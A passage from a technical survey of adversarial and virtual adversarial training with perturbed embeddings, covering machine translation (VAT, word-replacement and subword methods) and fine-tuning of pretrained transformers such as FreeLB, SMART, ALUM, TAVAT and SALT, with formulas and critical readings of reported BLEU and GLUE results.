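During training, the decoder receives the earlier words of the human translation. When it translates a new sentence, it receives the words it has already produced, so one mistake can lead to others. Perturbing the decoder's embeddings might therefore prepare it for earlier words that are slightly wrong, while perturbing the encoder's embeddings prepares the model for variation in the source.

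### Scoring translations with BLEU

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how many of a translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four consecutive words, also occur in a human reference translation. If the four proportions are p₁ to p₄, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4).

The factor B is 1 when the translation is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference. Without B, a model could score well by outputting only the few words it predicted with high probability.

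One reference translation in the tests by Sato and colleagues is "but my educated mother became a teacher." An ordinary model produced "my educated mother, though, became a teacher." If punctuation marks count as words, 7 of the 10 words in this output match the reference, as do 5 of its 9 pairs, 3 of its 8 triples and 1 of its 7 four-word sequences. This gives a BLEU score of 38.0. A model trained with VAT and extra data reproduced the reference exactly, for a score of 100.

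The lower-scoring translation is perfectly good, so BLEU exaggerates the difference here. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of these chance effects. Scores also depend on how the scoring script splits the text into words, so they are most reliable for comparing models within one paper.

### Where to add the perturbation

Sato's group compared three options: perturbing the encoder's embeddings, the decoder's, or both. For the encoder, let aᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ, and join these gradients into one long vector a. The perturbed embedding of word i is

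eᵢ + rᵢ, with rᵢ = ε · aᵢ/‖a‖.

This is the fast gradient method again, with one budget for the whole sentence. The decoder's formula is the same, with its own gradients and its own budget. When both sides are perturbed, the combined perturbation therefore has length √2 · ε. (As printed, the formulas use the gradient of the log-probability without a minus sign, which would make the correct translation more likely. This must be a slip, because the accompanying text describes a worst-case perturbation.)

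The group set ε to 1 in every experiment and weighted the adversarial term and the ordinary loss equally. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a 25-word sentence would move each embedding by 0.2. Their description doesn't include the normalisation that Miyato and colleagues used to stop a network from enlarging its embeddings, so the models may have been able to weaken the perturbations by making their embeddings larger.

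### Which direction did VAT use?

Sato's group defined the VAT perturbation by replacing the log-probability in these formulas with the KL divergence. This cannot work as written, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at r = 0. Standard VAT starts from a small random vector instead, but neither the paper nor the guide to the group's code, Ecosyste.ms' *Virtual Adversarial Training for NMT (Transformer model)* (2019), mentions one. The guide lists settings for the type of training, the budget and the position of the perturbation.

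The best evidence comes from a later paper, *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (Takase and Kiyono, 2021), which describes a version that takes the direction from the gradient of the ordinary loss and uses KL divergence only as the penalty. Kiyono was an author of both papers, and Sato shared his code for the second, so the 2019 experiments probably worked this way too. The two descriptions differ in that Takase and Kiyono's formula gives every word its own budget ε, which would make the whole perturbation five times as long in a 25-word sentence.

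This version of VAT takes its perturbation direction from the ordinary loss, which requires a human translation, so it cannot be used on untranslated sentences. Sato's group used only translated ones. Taking the direction from the ordinary loss avoids the extra gradient computation of a power iteration, because the backward pass for that loss can also supply the gradients for the embeddings.

The loss gradient is a reasonable substitute for VAT's usual direction, but not equivalent to it. At a single output position, the gradient equals Jᵀ(p − y), where J contains the derivatives of the word scores with respect to the input, p contains the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so the gradient lies within the directions that change the output to second order. Unlike a random vector, it has no component in the remaining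 directions. With two classes there is only one direction that changes the output to second order, so the loss gradient and VAT's eigenvector lie on the same line.

With more than two classes, the two directions can differ. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the perturbation acts directly on their scores. If the first word is correct, the angle between the line of the loss gradient and that of the dominant eigenvector is only 10°. If the third is correct, the angle is 69°. The two methods therefore differ most when the model's preferred word is wrong.

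This also affects how to interpret the comparison between VAT and plain adversarial training. Sato and colleagues attribute VAT's better results to label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the correct answer reveals that answer. But if both methods took their direction from the human translation, both perturbations contained the same information about it, and the methods differed in their training target. Plain adversarial training trains the model to predict the reference word, whereas the KL penalty trains it to keep the prediction it made on the clean input, including any probability it gave to other acceptable words. Leaked information about the reference is less useful in the second case.

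### Why one step is cruder for a sentence

A sentence has far more damaging directions than a two-class prediction. Ideally, VAT would compare the probabilities of all possible translations before and after the perturbation, but there are too many to list. The practical alternative is to add up the KL divergences at each output position, given the reference words before it:

D(r) = KL₁(r) + KL₂(r) + … + KLⱼ(r).

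The Hessian of D is then the sum of the Hessians for the separate positions. With two classes, the Hessian has only one positive eigenvalue, so one power iteration is enough.

This guarantee does not hold for translation. The standard Transformer uses 512 numbers per embedding, so a source sentence of 20 subwords has 10,240 numbers. The word probabilities at each output position depend on a vector of 512 numbers, so they can be sensitive to changes in up to 512 independent directions. Together, 20 output positions could be sensitive to all 10,240 directions.

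Suppose one eigenvalue is 4 and 100 others are 1, and a random starting vector contains equal parts of the 101 eigenvectors. After one power iteration, the vector is still 68° from the worst direction, and a step along the vector causes only about a third of the largest possible divergence. A second iteration reduces the angle to 32°. Real translation models may have a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest, which would make one iteration more accurate, but Sato's group did not measure the eigenvalues.

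The ordinary loss gradient has a different weakness, since it is the sum of the gradients for all the output words, and these can oppose each other. If the gradient for one word is (1, 0) and that for another is (−0.9, 0.1), their sum is (0.1, 0.1). A step of length ε in that direction raises the first word's loss by about 0.71ε but lowers the second's by about 0.57ε, making the second word easier to predict. Because the true loss curves, a step of the same length in a different direction could raise the sentence's total loss more.

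### Results on transcribed talks

Sato and colleagues used IWSLT 2016, a collection of transcribed and translated talks with about 190,000 German–English and 208,000 French–English sentence pairs for training. They tested an LSTM translator and a Transformer, which relies on attention instead of recurrence. The table gives English-to-German BLEU scores on the 2013 and 2014 test sets, averaged over five training runs.

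| Model and training | No perturbation | Encoder | Decoder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, adversarial | 27.73 / 23.98 | 28.73 / 24.90 | 27.44 / 23.71 | 28.47 / 24.78 |
| LSTM, VAT | 27.73 / 23.98 | 29.03 / 24.75 | 27.49 / 23.20 | 29.47 / 24.92 |
| Transformer, adversarial | 29.15 / 25.19 | 29.04 / 25.16 | 28.95 / 25.75 | 29.61 / 25.78 |
| Transformer, VAT | 29.15 / 25.19 | 29.95 / 26.00 | 29.62 / 25.88 | 30.13 / 26.06 |

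VAT on both sides gave the best results for both models, raising the Transformer's scores by 0.98 and 0.87 points. With plain adversarial training, the LSTM did better on both test sets when only the encoder's embeddings were perturbed, an exception to the group's statement that perturbing both sides "consistently outperformed" perturbing only one. VAT scored higher than adversarial training in ten of the twelve comparisons, though the group describes it as consistently better. The exceptions are the LSTM's 2014 scores with only the encoder or only the decoder perturbed.

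The choice between perturbing the encoder and the decoder mattered much more for the LSTM. Perturbing only its decoder lowered the score in all four cases. For the Transformer with VAT, perturbing the decoder as well as the encoder raised the score by 0.18 and 0.06 points, too little to be convincing on test sets of about 1,000 sentences. The larger total perturbation budget could also explain gains this small, since the group did not tune ε.

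The same VAT settings improved the Transformer in the other three directions. The group also combined VAT with back-translation, a common way to get more training data. Back-translation uses a model for the reverse direction to translate ordinary text in the target language, and pairs each sentence with its machine translation.

| Direction | Transformer | With VAT | With back-translation | With both |
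|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 34.22 / 30.19 | 35.06 / 31.10 | 35.44 / 31.08 | 36.43 / 32.53 |
| French to English | 38.87 / 37.20 | 40.09 / 37.89 | 40.44 / 38.42 | 41.29 / 39.76 |
| English to German | 29.15 / 25.19 | 30.13 / 26.06 | 30.73 / 26.02 | 31.99 / 27.20 |
| English to French | 40.43 / 37.90 | 41.13 / 38.64 | 41.74 / 39.03 | 43.41 / 40.15 |

VAT improved all 16 scores, by an average of 0.87 points without back-translation and 1.23 with it. The larger gain with back-translation is surprising, because a regulariser should help less when there is more data. This may be because back-translated source sentences contain machine errors, so a model benefits from learning to tolerate small changes in its input. Adding plain adversarial training to VAT improved six of the eight scores without back-translation, but only two of the eight with it.

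Takase and Kiyono's results fit the usual pattern better. On 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, the perturbations raised BLEU from 35.22 to 36.09. On 4.5 million English–German pairs, the gain was 0.13 points for a standard Transformer and 0.46 for a larger one. With another 20 million back-translated pairs and a still larger network, the gain was 0.41 points. Takase and Kiyono also tested the perturbations on correcting grammatical errors, which models can treat as translation from faulty into correct English. On one test set, a score that weights precision above recall rose from 64.74 to 65.90. The perturbations more than halved training speed, and randomly dropping words gave comparable results with almost no extra computation.

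### Perturbing the output words

A perturbation can also be added to the last layer of a model, where the worst direction has an exact formula. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019) used this approach for language and translation models in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*. These models summarise the context as a vector h and give each word i a score wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is the word's output embedding. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

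Suppose every output embedding may move by up to ε/2. The worst case for the correct word is that its own score falls by ε‖h‖/2 while all the others rise by the same amount. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so this is the same as lowering only the correct word's score by ε‖h‖. The worst perturbation of its embedding is therefore

δ = −ε · h/‖h‖.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the correct word's score falls by 0.5. If that score was 2 and the only competing word scores 1, the correct word's probability falls from 0.731 to 0.622. The method needs no linear approximation and no additional backward pass, since the model has already computed h. The group treated the perturbation as a constant when updating the weights, because training diverged within a few epochs when they let the gradient flow through ‖h‖.

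They also made ε proportional to the length of the word's embedding, usually 0.5% of it. The perturbation then grows with the embedding, so the model cannot make it negligible by enlarging the embeddings, which Miyato and colleagues prevented with normalisation.

The exact formula also explains why this training moves words apart. If word i still has the highest score in some context despite the perturbation, then wᵢ·h − ε‖h‖ is greater than wⱼ·h for every other word j. So (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h is greater than ε‖h‖, which is possible only if the two embeddings are more than ε apart. Wang's group confirmed that the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour increased in a trained model. Adversarial training had a similar effect on "good" and "bad" in the film-review classifier, but without a guarantee.

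For language models, the group measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 50 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The method lowered the test perplexity of an LSTM model from 57.30 to 55.01 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, and from 65.80 to 61.56 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity fell less on a Wikipedia collection of 103 million words, from 33.0 to 31.6.

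On English-to-German translation, BLEU rose from 27.30 to 28.43 for the standard Transformer and from 28.40 to 29.52 for the larger version. On German-to-English translation with the smaller IWSLT 2014 collection, a small Transformer improved from 32.47 to 33.61. These gains are similar to those of Sato and colleagues and need almost no extra computation. The evidence is weaker, however, because the English–German baselines are the figures published with the original Transformer, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also added a small amount of random noise to the input embeddings to speed up convergence, gradually reducing it to zero over training.

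### Random noise or similar words

Other researchers wanted translation models to handle changes in wording, so they used perturbations better suited to that goal. Models can be very sensitive to such changes. In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) replaced one word in each sentence of a Chinese test set with a synonym, and 69.74% of the English translations changed.

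One training method chooses perturbations at random, without using gradients to find the worst ones. One version adds Gaussian noise to every source embedding, and the other replaces up to a fifth of the words with random words, favouring those with similar embeddings. The model is trained to produce the correct translation from the perturbed sentence. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the encoder's outputs for original and perturbed sentences, while the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. The method is called "adversarial" because the two networks are trained against each other.

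On clean text, adding noise to the embeddings during training improved Chinese–English translation by an average of 2.59 BLEU points, compared with 1.75 for replacing words. The ranking reversed when the group tested the models on sentences with randomly replaced words. With five replacements per sentence, the ordinary model scored 21.03, the noise-trained model 24.57 and the model trained on replacements 30.42. The last model had an advantage because the test resembled its training.

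### Letting the gradient choose a word

A gradient can also select real words. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used it to alter both the source sentence and the words that the decoder receives. To replace a source word, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the translation loss with respect to the word's embedding.
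2. Use a language model to find the ten most probable words for that position, excluding the original.
3. For each candidate, compute the vector from the original word's embedding to the candidate's.
4. Choose the candidate whose vector has the smallest angle to g.

The language model limits the replacements to words that keep the sentence fairly natural, and the gradient selects the most damaging of these. In the Chinese–English experiments, the algorithm replaced a quarter of the source words. It then replaced half of the decoder's input words, favouring those with strong attention links to the changed source words. The translation model had to produce the original translation despite both sets of changes. Generating the changes added at most 20% to the training time.

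Step 4 ranks candidates only by angle and ignores distance. If g is (1, 0), a candidate that moves the embedding by (0.5, 0.1) ranks above one that moves it by (2, 1), because its angle to g is smaller. By the linear approximation, the second candidate would raise the loss four times as much.

The method raised Chinese–English scores by an average of 2.25 points across six test and validation sets. On English–German translation, the standard Transformer improved from 27.30 to 28.34 and the larger one from 28.40 to 30.01. The group also reimplemented several competing methods on the same Transformer, including the embedding perturbations of Miyato and colleagues. The table gives scores on the Chinese–English validation set, first on the original sentences and then with 15% of the words replaced by words with similar embeddings.

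| Training | Original sentences | 15% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 35.71 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 45.11 | 36.44 |
| Similar words and a discriminator | 45.78 | 38.46 |
| Words chosen by gradient | 46.95 | 39.89 |

Training with perturbed embeddings did little to make the model more robust to changes in wording. Its advantage over ordinary training grew only from 0.52 to 0.73 points when words were replaced, while the advantage of training with gradient-chosen words grew from 2.36 to 4.18. Cheng and colleagues observed that the model can quickly adjust to perturbations of its embeddings. It could do so by enlarging the embeddings, though they don't report testing this.

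Most of the advantage of Cheng's method on clean text seems to come from changing the decoder's input, so the clean scores don't show that real words are much better than perturbed vectors. Cheng's group tested the parts of the method separately. Training the shared embeddings on the language-model task as well raised the score to 45.08, before any words were replaced. Adding source replacements raised it only to 45.23, about the same as perturbed embeddings. Adding decoder replacements instead raised it to 46.26. In the LSTM results of Sato and colleagues, by contrast, perturbing the decoder's embeddings alone did harm.

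### Between real words, and between spellings of the same word

Some of the same researchers later combined replacement words with embedding vectors. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvAug*, argue that a limit on the Euclidean norm doesn't guarantee that a perturbed embedding keeps its meaning, but they also found the sentences produced by the 2019 method unnatural. Their method generates two altered versions of a sentence and mixes the embeddings word by word:

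e = λe′ + (1 − λ)e″,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one version has "large" and the other "huge" in the same position, the model receives a vector somewhere between the two. The result usually isn't a word, but it lies between two words that the language model considered plausible. A gradient step can end anywhere within the budget.

The penalty is the sum of KL divergences over output positions, with the clean prediction held fixed, as in VAT. The group found that using the clean prediction as the target worked better than using the reference words, which supports the idea that VAT's advantage in translation comes partly from its target. AdvAug also mixes the embeddings of unrelated sentence pairs, but mixing alone improved results only marginally. The largest gains across three translation benchmarks were 4.9 BLEU points over the Transformer and 3.3 over the 2019 method.

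*Adversarial Subword Regularization* avoids the problem of meaning altogether by leaving the text unchanged. A tokeniser can often split a word in several ways, such as "un" and "happy" or "unh" and "appy", and each split gives the model different embeddings. *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a method that picks words at random and chooses the split s that maximises

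g · [e(s) − e(s₀)],

where s₀ is the current split and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its embeddings. This is the linear estimate of the rise in loss, so it takes distance into account as well as angle. The method alters source and target sentences in this way and trains only on the altered versions. It guarantees that the meaning stays the same, which neither a norm limit nor a language model can do, but it can't prepare a model for a synonym or a different inflection.

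### Recent work on translation

Embedding perturbations are also used in speech translation. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) describes a way to train a speech translator against altered words without producing altered recordings. The method first brings the representations of speech and text close together. It then replaces parts of the speech representation with the text embeddings of the corresponding words whose inflections an attack has changed. For the remaining words, it mixes clean speech and text embeddings. The speech encoder stays fixed while the rest of the model learns to give the correct translation.

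The paper compares this step to VAT, but the two are only loosely similar. Here, the altered embeddings come from actual word changes, and the model is trained on the correct translation instead of its own prediction.

Another recent approach, *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), uses reinforcement learning instead of the translator's gradients to train a model to write sentences that are difficult to translate. It measures difficulty without a human reference, either by translating the sentence and estimating the quality of the result or by predicting the difficulty from the source sentence alone. The model can write entirely new sentences, whereas an embedding perturbation always stays close to a sentence in the training data.

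## How were the methods adapted to pretrained transformers?

By 2019, most researchers working on text classification started from a large pretrained transformer. BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads a text and computes a vector for each token. Its pretraining consists mainly of filling in hidden words. RoBERTa has the same design, but its developers pretrained it on far more text. Developers fine-tune such a model for a task by replacing its top layer with a small classifier and briefly training the whole network on labelled examples.

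Labelled datasets for fine-tuning are often tiny compared with the model. RoBERTa-large has 356 million weights, and one popular task has only 2,500 training examples. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) argue that "aggressive fine-tuning" under these conditions makes a model overfit. People had tried to prevent this with small learning rates or by training only some of the layers, but these methods took a lot of tuning. Perturbed embeddings were an obvious alternative, because Miyato and colleagues had already used them to regularise a pretrained LSTM when labels were scarce. Their VAT penalty also used unlabelled reviews, whereas the fine-tuning methods below use only labelled examples.

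### GLUE and the luck of the seed

Researchers mostly compared these methods on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). GLUE includes tasks with little training data to favour models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Development examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 276 |
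| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,700 | 408 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Whether a snippet of a film review is positive | 67,000 | 872 |
| MNLI | Whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | 20,000 |

Developers choose their settings using the development examples and send their test predictions to a server for scoring. One percentage point on the RTE development set is fewer than three examples. Scores are accuracies unless stated otherwise. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

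GLUE scores from 2019 to 2021 are out of date, and the best systems had already passed the benchmark's human score of 87.1 by September 2019. Comparisons between training methods on the same model are still useful if they account for chance. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) describes how the same training procedure can produce very different models, some of them useless, when only the random seed changes. The seed determines such things as the order of the examples and the starting weights of the new classifier. A gain of a point or two from a single run on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

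### FreeLB: using every gradient along the way

PGD finds a stronger perturbation than a single step does, but it throws away most of its work. Each ascent step runs the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient with respect to the input. The same backward pass can supply the gradient with respect to the weights at almost no extra cost, but PGD uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, keep the weight gradients from all the steps. For each batch, their method works as follows:

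1. Choose a small random perturbation r of the embeddings.
2. Compute the loss on the correct label at the perturbed embeddings, and its gradients with respect to both r and the weights.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move r a distance α along its own gradient, and shorten it to length ε if it is now longer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K rounds.
6. Update the weights once, using the running total.

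FreeLB stands for "free large batch", because its update is the same as for a batch K times larger that contains each example at K different perturbations. An earlier method, FreeAT, instead updates the weights at every step. This takes less computation per update, but each perturbation was computed for the previous weights, so it is slightly out of date.

With K = 3, FreeLB needs three backward passes per update. PGD with three steps needs four, if the last one is only for the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning needs one. FreeLB therefore saves computation only relative to PGD, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it still adds significant overhead.

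The perturbations are also less adversarial than the description suggests. Training never uses the result of the last ascent step, so with K = 2, half of the weight gradient comes from the random starting point and half from a perturbation after one step. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 for four of eight GLUE tasks and K = 3 for the others. On RTE, ε was 0.15 and α was 0.03. The random start has a typical length of ε/√3, or 0.087, and the two steps that count add at most 0.06 in the direction of the gradient. Most of the perturbation's length is therefore random, although the adversarial part probably has more effect on the loss. (R3F, a later method, dropped the search and kept only the noise.)

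Dropout is a further complication because it switches off different parts of the network at each ascent step. Zhu and colleagues therefore switch off the same parts in all K steps. They tested this with RoBERTa-large and five random seeds. The table gives median scores on the development sets, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
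| FreeLB, new dropout at each step | 87.14 (1.29) | 69.31 (1.16) | 90.93 (0.66) |
| FreeLB, same dropout at each step | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |

The gain on CoLA is convincing, and the gain on RTE is probably real, though it amounts to seven sentence pairs. The gain on MRPC could be chance. Holding the dropout fixed accounts for about half of the improvement on CoLA and two fifths on RTE. Plain PGD used slightly more computation than FreeLB and scored lower, reaching 69.7 on CoLA and 87.4 on RTE. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were smaller on larger tasks. On MNLI, for example, the score rose from 90.2 to 90.6.

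On the GLUE test server, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a smaller model with 110 million weights, from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven fine-tuned models combined for each task. Neither result was reported with its variation across random seeds. FreeLB also raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on difficult school science questions from 64.44% to 65.36%. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, accuracy on the development set rose from 77.56% to 78.81%, but accuracy on the test set was 72.2%, compared with 72.1% in an earlier report on RoBERTa.

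Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the loss could rise when they perturbed the embeddings of correctly classified examples. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB. After PGD training it was 0.0128, about twenty times the figure for ordinary fine-tuning, so training on perturbations did not always make a model less sensitive to them.

### SMART: a smoothness penalty and a limit on each update

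Jiang and colleagues combined two restraints on fine-tuning. The first is essentially VAT's penalty, except that it adds the KL divergences in both directions. When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the penalty is the squared change in its output.

The other restraint, which they call Bregman proximal point optimisation, limits how much each update can change the model's predictions. It measures the same two-way divergence, but on unperturbed text, between the current model and a running average of its earlier weights. The full objective is

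loss + λ × smoothness penalty + μ × change from the averaged model.

Penalising changes in the predictions instead of the weights lets a weight change freely if the change doesn't affect the predictions. The penalty also helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining, because the running average of the weights starts from their pretrained values. Mean Teacher used the same kind of averaged model.

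Each training step goes as follows:

1. Add tiny random noise to the embeddings, so that the divergence has a gradient.
2. Compute the gradient of the two-way divergence with respect to the perturbed embeddings, and divide it by its largest entry.
3. Take a step of size 0.001 along this gradient, then clip every entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights using all three parts of the objective, and then update the running average.

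Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001, a hundredth of the step size, so any entry whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest reaches the limit, and the result is close to a sign step. For a 128-token input to RoBERTa-large, which uses 1,024 numbers per token, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most 0.0036, about a fortieth of FreeLB's budget on RTE. By the second-order approximation, the penalty would stay below 0.013 even if the largest eigenvalue λ₁ were 1,000. If the experiments used the settings as printed, the penalty can have mattered only where the model was very sensitive to small changes in the embeddings.

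The reported gains were nevertheless large on small datasets. With BERT-base, SMART raised RTE from 63.5 to 71.2 and CoLA from 54.7 to 59.1 on the development sets, while MNLI rose from 84.5 to 85.6. With RoBERTa-large, RTE rose from 86.6 to 92.0. The main tables give no spread across seeds. On the RTE test set, a single RoBERTa model trained with SMART scored 87.9, slightly below the 88.2 of the original RoBERTa entry, which combined several models. The single model's overall test score was 88.4, compared with 89.7 for T5, which has 11 billion weights, and 89.9 for SMART combined with training on several tasks at once.

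When Jiang and colleagues removed one restraint at a time, the results depended on the task. On MNLI, removing the smoothness penalty lost 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained, while removing the limit on updates lost 0.2. This is fairly good evidence for the penalty, because MNLI has 20,000 development examples. On RTE, the score was 70.8 without the penalty and 71.2 without the limit. The penalty made a difference of only one sentence pair, and either restraint alone gave almost the whole gain of 7.7 points. Since two such different changes had nearly the same effect, the most likely explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning had done badly on RTE and either change was enough to fix it.

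### ALUM: perturbations during pretraining

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved VAT's penalty to pretraining. Their method, ALUM, adds it to the loss for predicting hidden words. As in translation, VAT suits this task because several words are often acceptable, and VAT lets the model keep the probability it gave to each. The group found that pretraining benefited from a heavy penalty. They weighted the penalty ten times as heavily as the ordinary loss in pretraining, and equally in fine-tuning.

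ALUM finds each perturbation with one gradient step from a random start, using the same ε and step size as SMART. To save time, it applies the penalty only in the second half of pretraining. It also drops SMART's limit on updates, which the group considered computationally demanding and largely unnecessary with this schedule. Each step with the penalty takes about 1.5 times longer than an ordinary one.

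ALUM's extra computation could by itself improve the model. As a control, Liu and colleagues pretrained another BERT without perturbations for 1.6 million steps instead of one million, which took about as long as ALUM.

| Pretraining of BERT-base | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
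| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, and version 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Longer training accounts for between a third and a half of ALUM's advantage over the standard BERT. The rest remains when training time is equal, although the group reports no spread across runs. Repeating the comparison would take ten more days of pretraining for each ALUM model.

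Liu and colleagues also continued pretraining RoBERTa-large for another 100,000 steps. Ordinary training raised MNLI accuracy from 90.2 to 90.3, while ALUM raised it to 90.9. Gains on the small tasks were modest, from 86.6 to 87.3 on RTE and from 67.8 to 68.2 on CoLA. The ALUM figures are averages over five runs, again reported without a spread, and the RoBERTa figures come from its original paper.

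ALUM improved more on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, scoring 57.0% on the test set compared with 49.7% for RoBERTa-large. SMART had already reached 57.1% by changing only the fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than more pretraining. Using both methods added 1.1 points to ALUM's score on the development set, so most of their benefits seem to overlap.

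### TAVAT: a different budget for each token

FreeLB limits the length of the perturbation for a whole sentence and starts from fresh noise each time. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, argue that starting afresh wastes information, because a word, unlike a pixel, often plays a similar role in different inputs. Their method stores a perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a batch, its perturbation starts from the stored vector, and the result of the ascent steps then replaces that vector.

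TAVAT also scales each token's perturbation separately. At every step, a token's perturbation moves a distance α along its own gradient and is then multiplied by

nᵢ = ‖rᵢ‖ / (the largest ‖rⱼ‖ in the sentence),

where the lengths are those before the step. Suppose three tokens have perturbations of length 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and each grows by 0.1 in the same direction. The new lengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are multiplied by 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5. The largest perturbation was four times the smallest and is now ten times as large. The method therefore concentrates the perturbation on a few tokens. Li and Qiu present this as giving larger budgets to tokens with larger gradients, but the formula depends on how far each token has already moved. An ordinary Euclidean step, meanwhile, already moves tokens in proportion to their gradients.

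TAVAT adds these token perturbations to an ordinary FreeLB perturbation of the whole sentence, with the same limit ε on each. The total perturbation can therefore be twice as large as FreeLB's, which makes the two methods harder to compare. Despite the word "virtual" in its full name, Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training, the method uses the correct labels.

With BERT-base, TAVAT scored 74.0 on the RTE development set, compared with 70.0 for FreeLB. Replacing the stored perturbations with random ones lowered the score to 73.0, and removing the scaling lowered it to 72.5. Li and Qiu don't report how much scores varied across random seeds. Their abstract reports that the GLUE test score rose from 78.3 to 80.9, but 78.3 is BERT's official score on nine tasks and 80.9 is TAVAT's average over eight. On the same eight tasks, TAVAT scored 1.6 points higher than BERT, which scored 79.3, and about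 0.4 higher than FreeLB.

Li and Qiu added the stored perturbations to BERT's embeddings and then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. The RTE score rose from 63.5 to 72.0 with perturbations from RTE itself, and to 70.0 with perturbations from CoLA, a quite different task. They conclude that the stored vectors contain some generally useful information about words. Alternatively, the baseline may have been so poor that almost any change to the starting point improved it.

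### DeBERTa: normalising before perturbing

FreeLB dropped the normalisation that Miyato and colleagues had used to keep a network from enlarging its embeddings. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) brought back a form of it to make adversarial training more stable. Training had been unstable because the lengths of embeddings vary between words and between models, so the same perturbation is large for one word and negligible for another. The lengths vary more in models with billions of weights.

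Scale-invariant fine-tuning first normalises the word embeddings and then applies a VAT perturbation to the normalised vectors. The idea comes from layer normalisation, which shifts and scales the entries of each vector to have mean 0 and variance 1. If it normalises the same way, every word's embedding has the same length, whereas under the 2016 normalisation, rare words could have much longer embeddings.

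He and colleagues used the method only for their largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The model scored 89.9 and was the first single model to pass the human score of 89.8. They write that normalisation substantially improved the results, especially for larger models, but they give no score without it. The model also had a new architecture and more pretraining data than its smaller versions, so this result doesn't show how much the perturbations contributed.

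### SALT: accounting for how the perturbation changes

All the methods so far treat the perturbation as a constant when they update the weights, even though the perturbation depends on the weights. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) includes this dependence in its updates. Its method, SALT, is named after an economic model in which one firm moves first, knowing how its competitor will respond.

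Write the VAT penalty as D(r, θ), where the perturbation r is itself a function of the weights θ. The full gradient is

dD/dθ = ∂D/∂θ + (∂D/∂r)(dr/dθ).

Ordinary VAT uses only the first term, which holds r constant. The second term accounts for the effect of the weights on r. For example, suppose the penalty is D = ½(θr)², with a single input and a single weight θ = 2, and r starts at 0.1 and takes one ascent step of size 0.25. The gradient with respect to r is θ²r = 0.4, so r becomes 0.2. With r held constant at 0.2, the gradient with respect to θ is θr² = 0.08. But a larger θ would also have made the step longer. At the new r, dr/dθ is 0.1 and ∂D/∂r is 0.8, so the second term adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and doubles the gradient to 0.16.

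If a budget of 0.15 had limited the step, r would have been 0.15 for any nearby value of θ, and the second term would have been zero. In general, the second term is zero when r is exactly the worst perturbation in the budget. It can matter when a method takes only one or two steps and stops well short of the worst case. SALT's settings on GLUE seem to fit this description. Its budget was 1.0, but with at most two steps of at most 0.0005 per entry, even the longest input BERT accepts would be perturbed by at most about 0.6.

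SALT computes the second term by unrolling, which means keeping a record of the ascent steps and differentiating through them:

1. Start from small random noise r.
2. Take one or two ascent steps on D, recording how each result depends on the weights.
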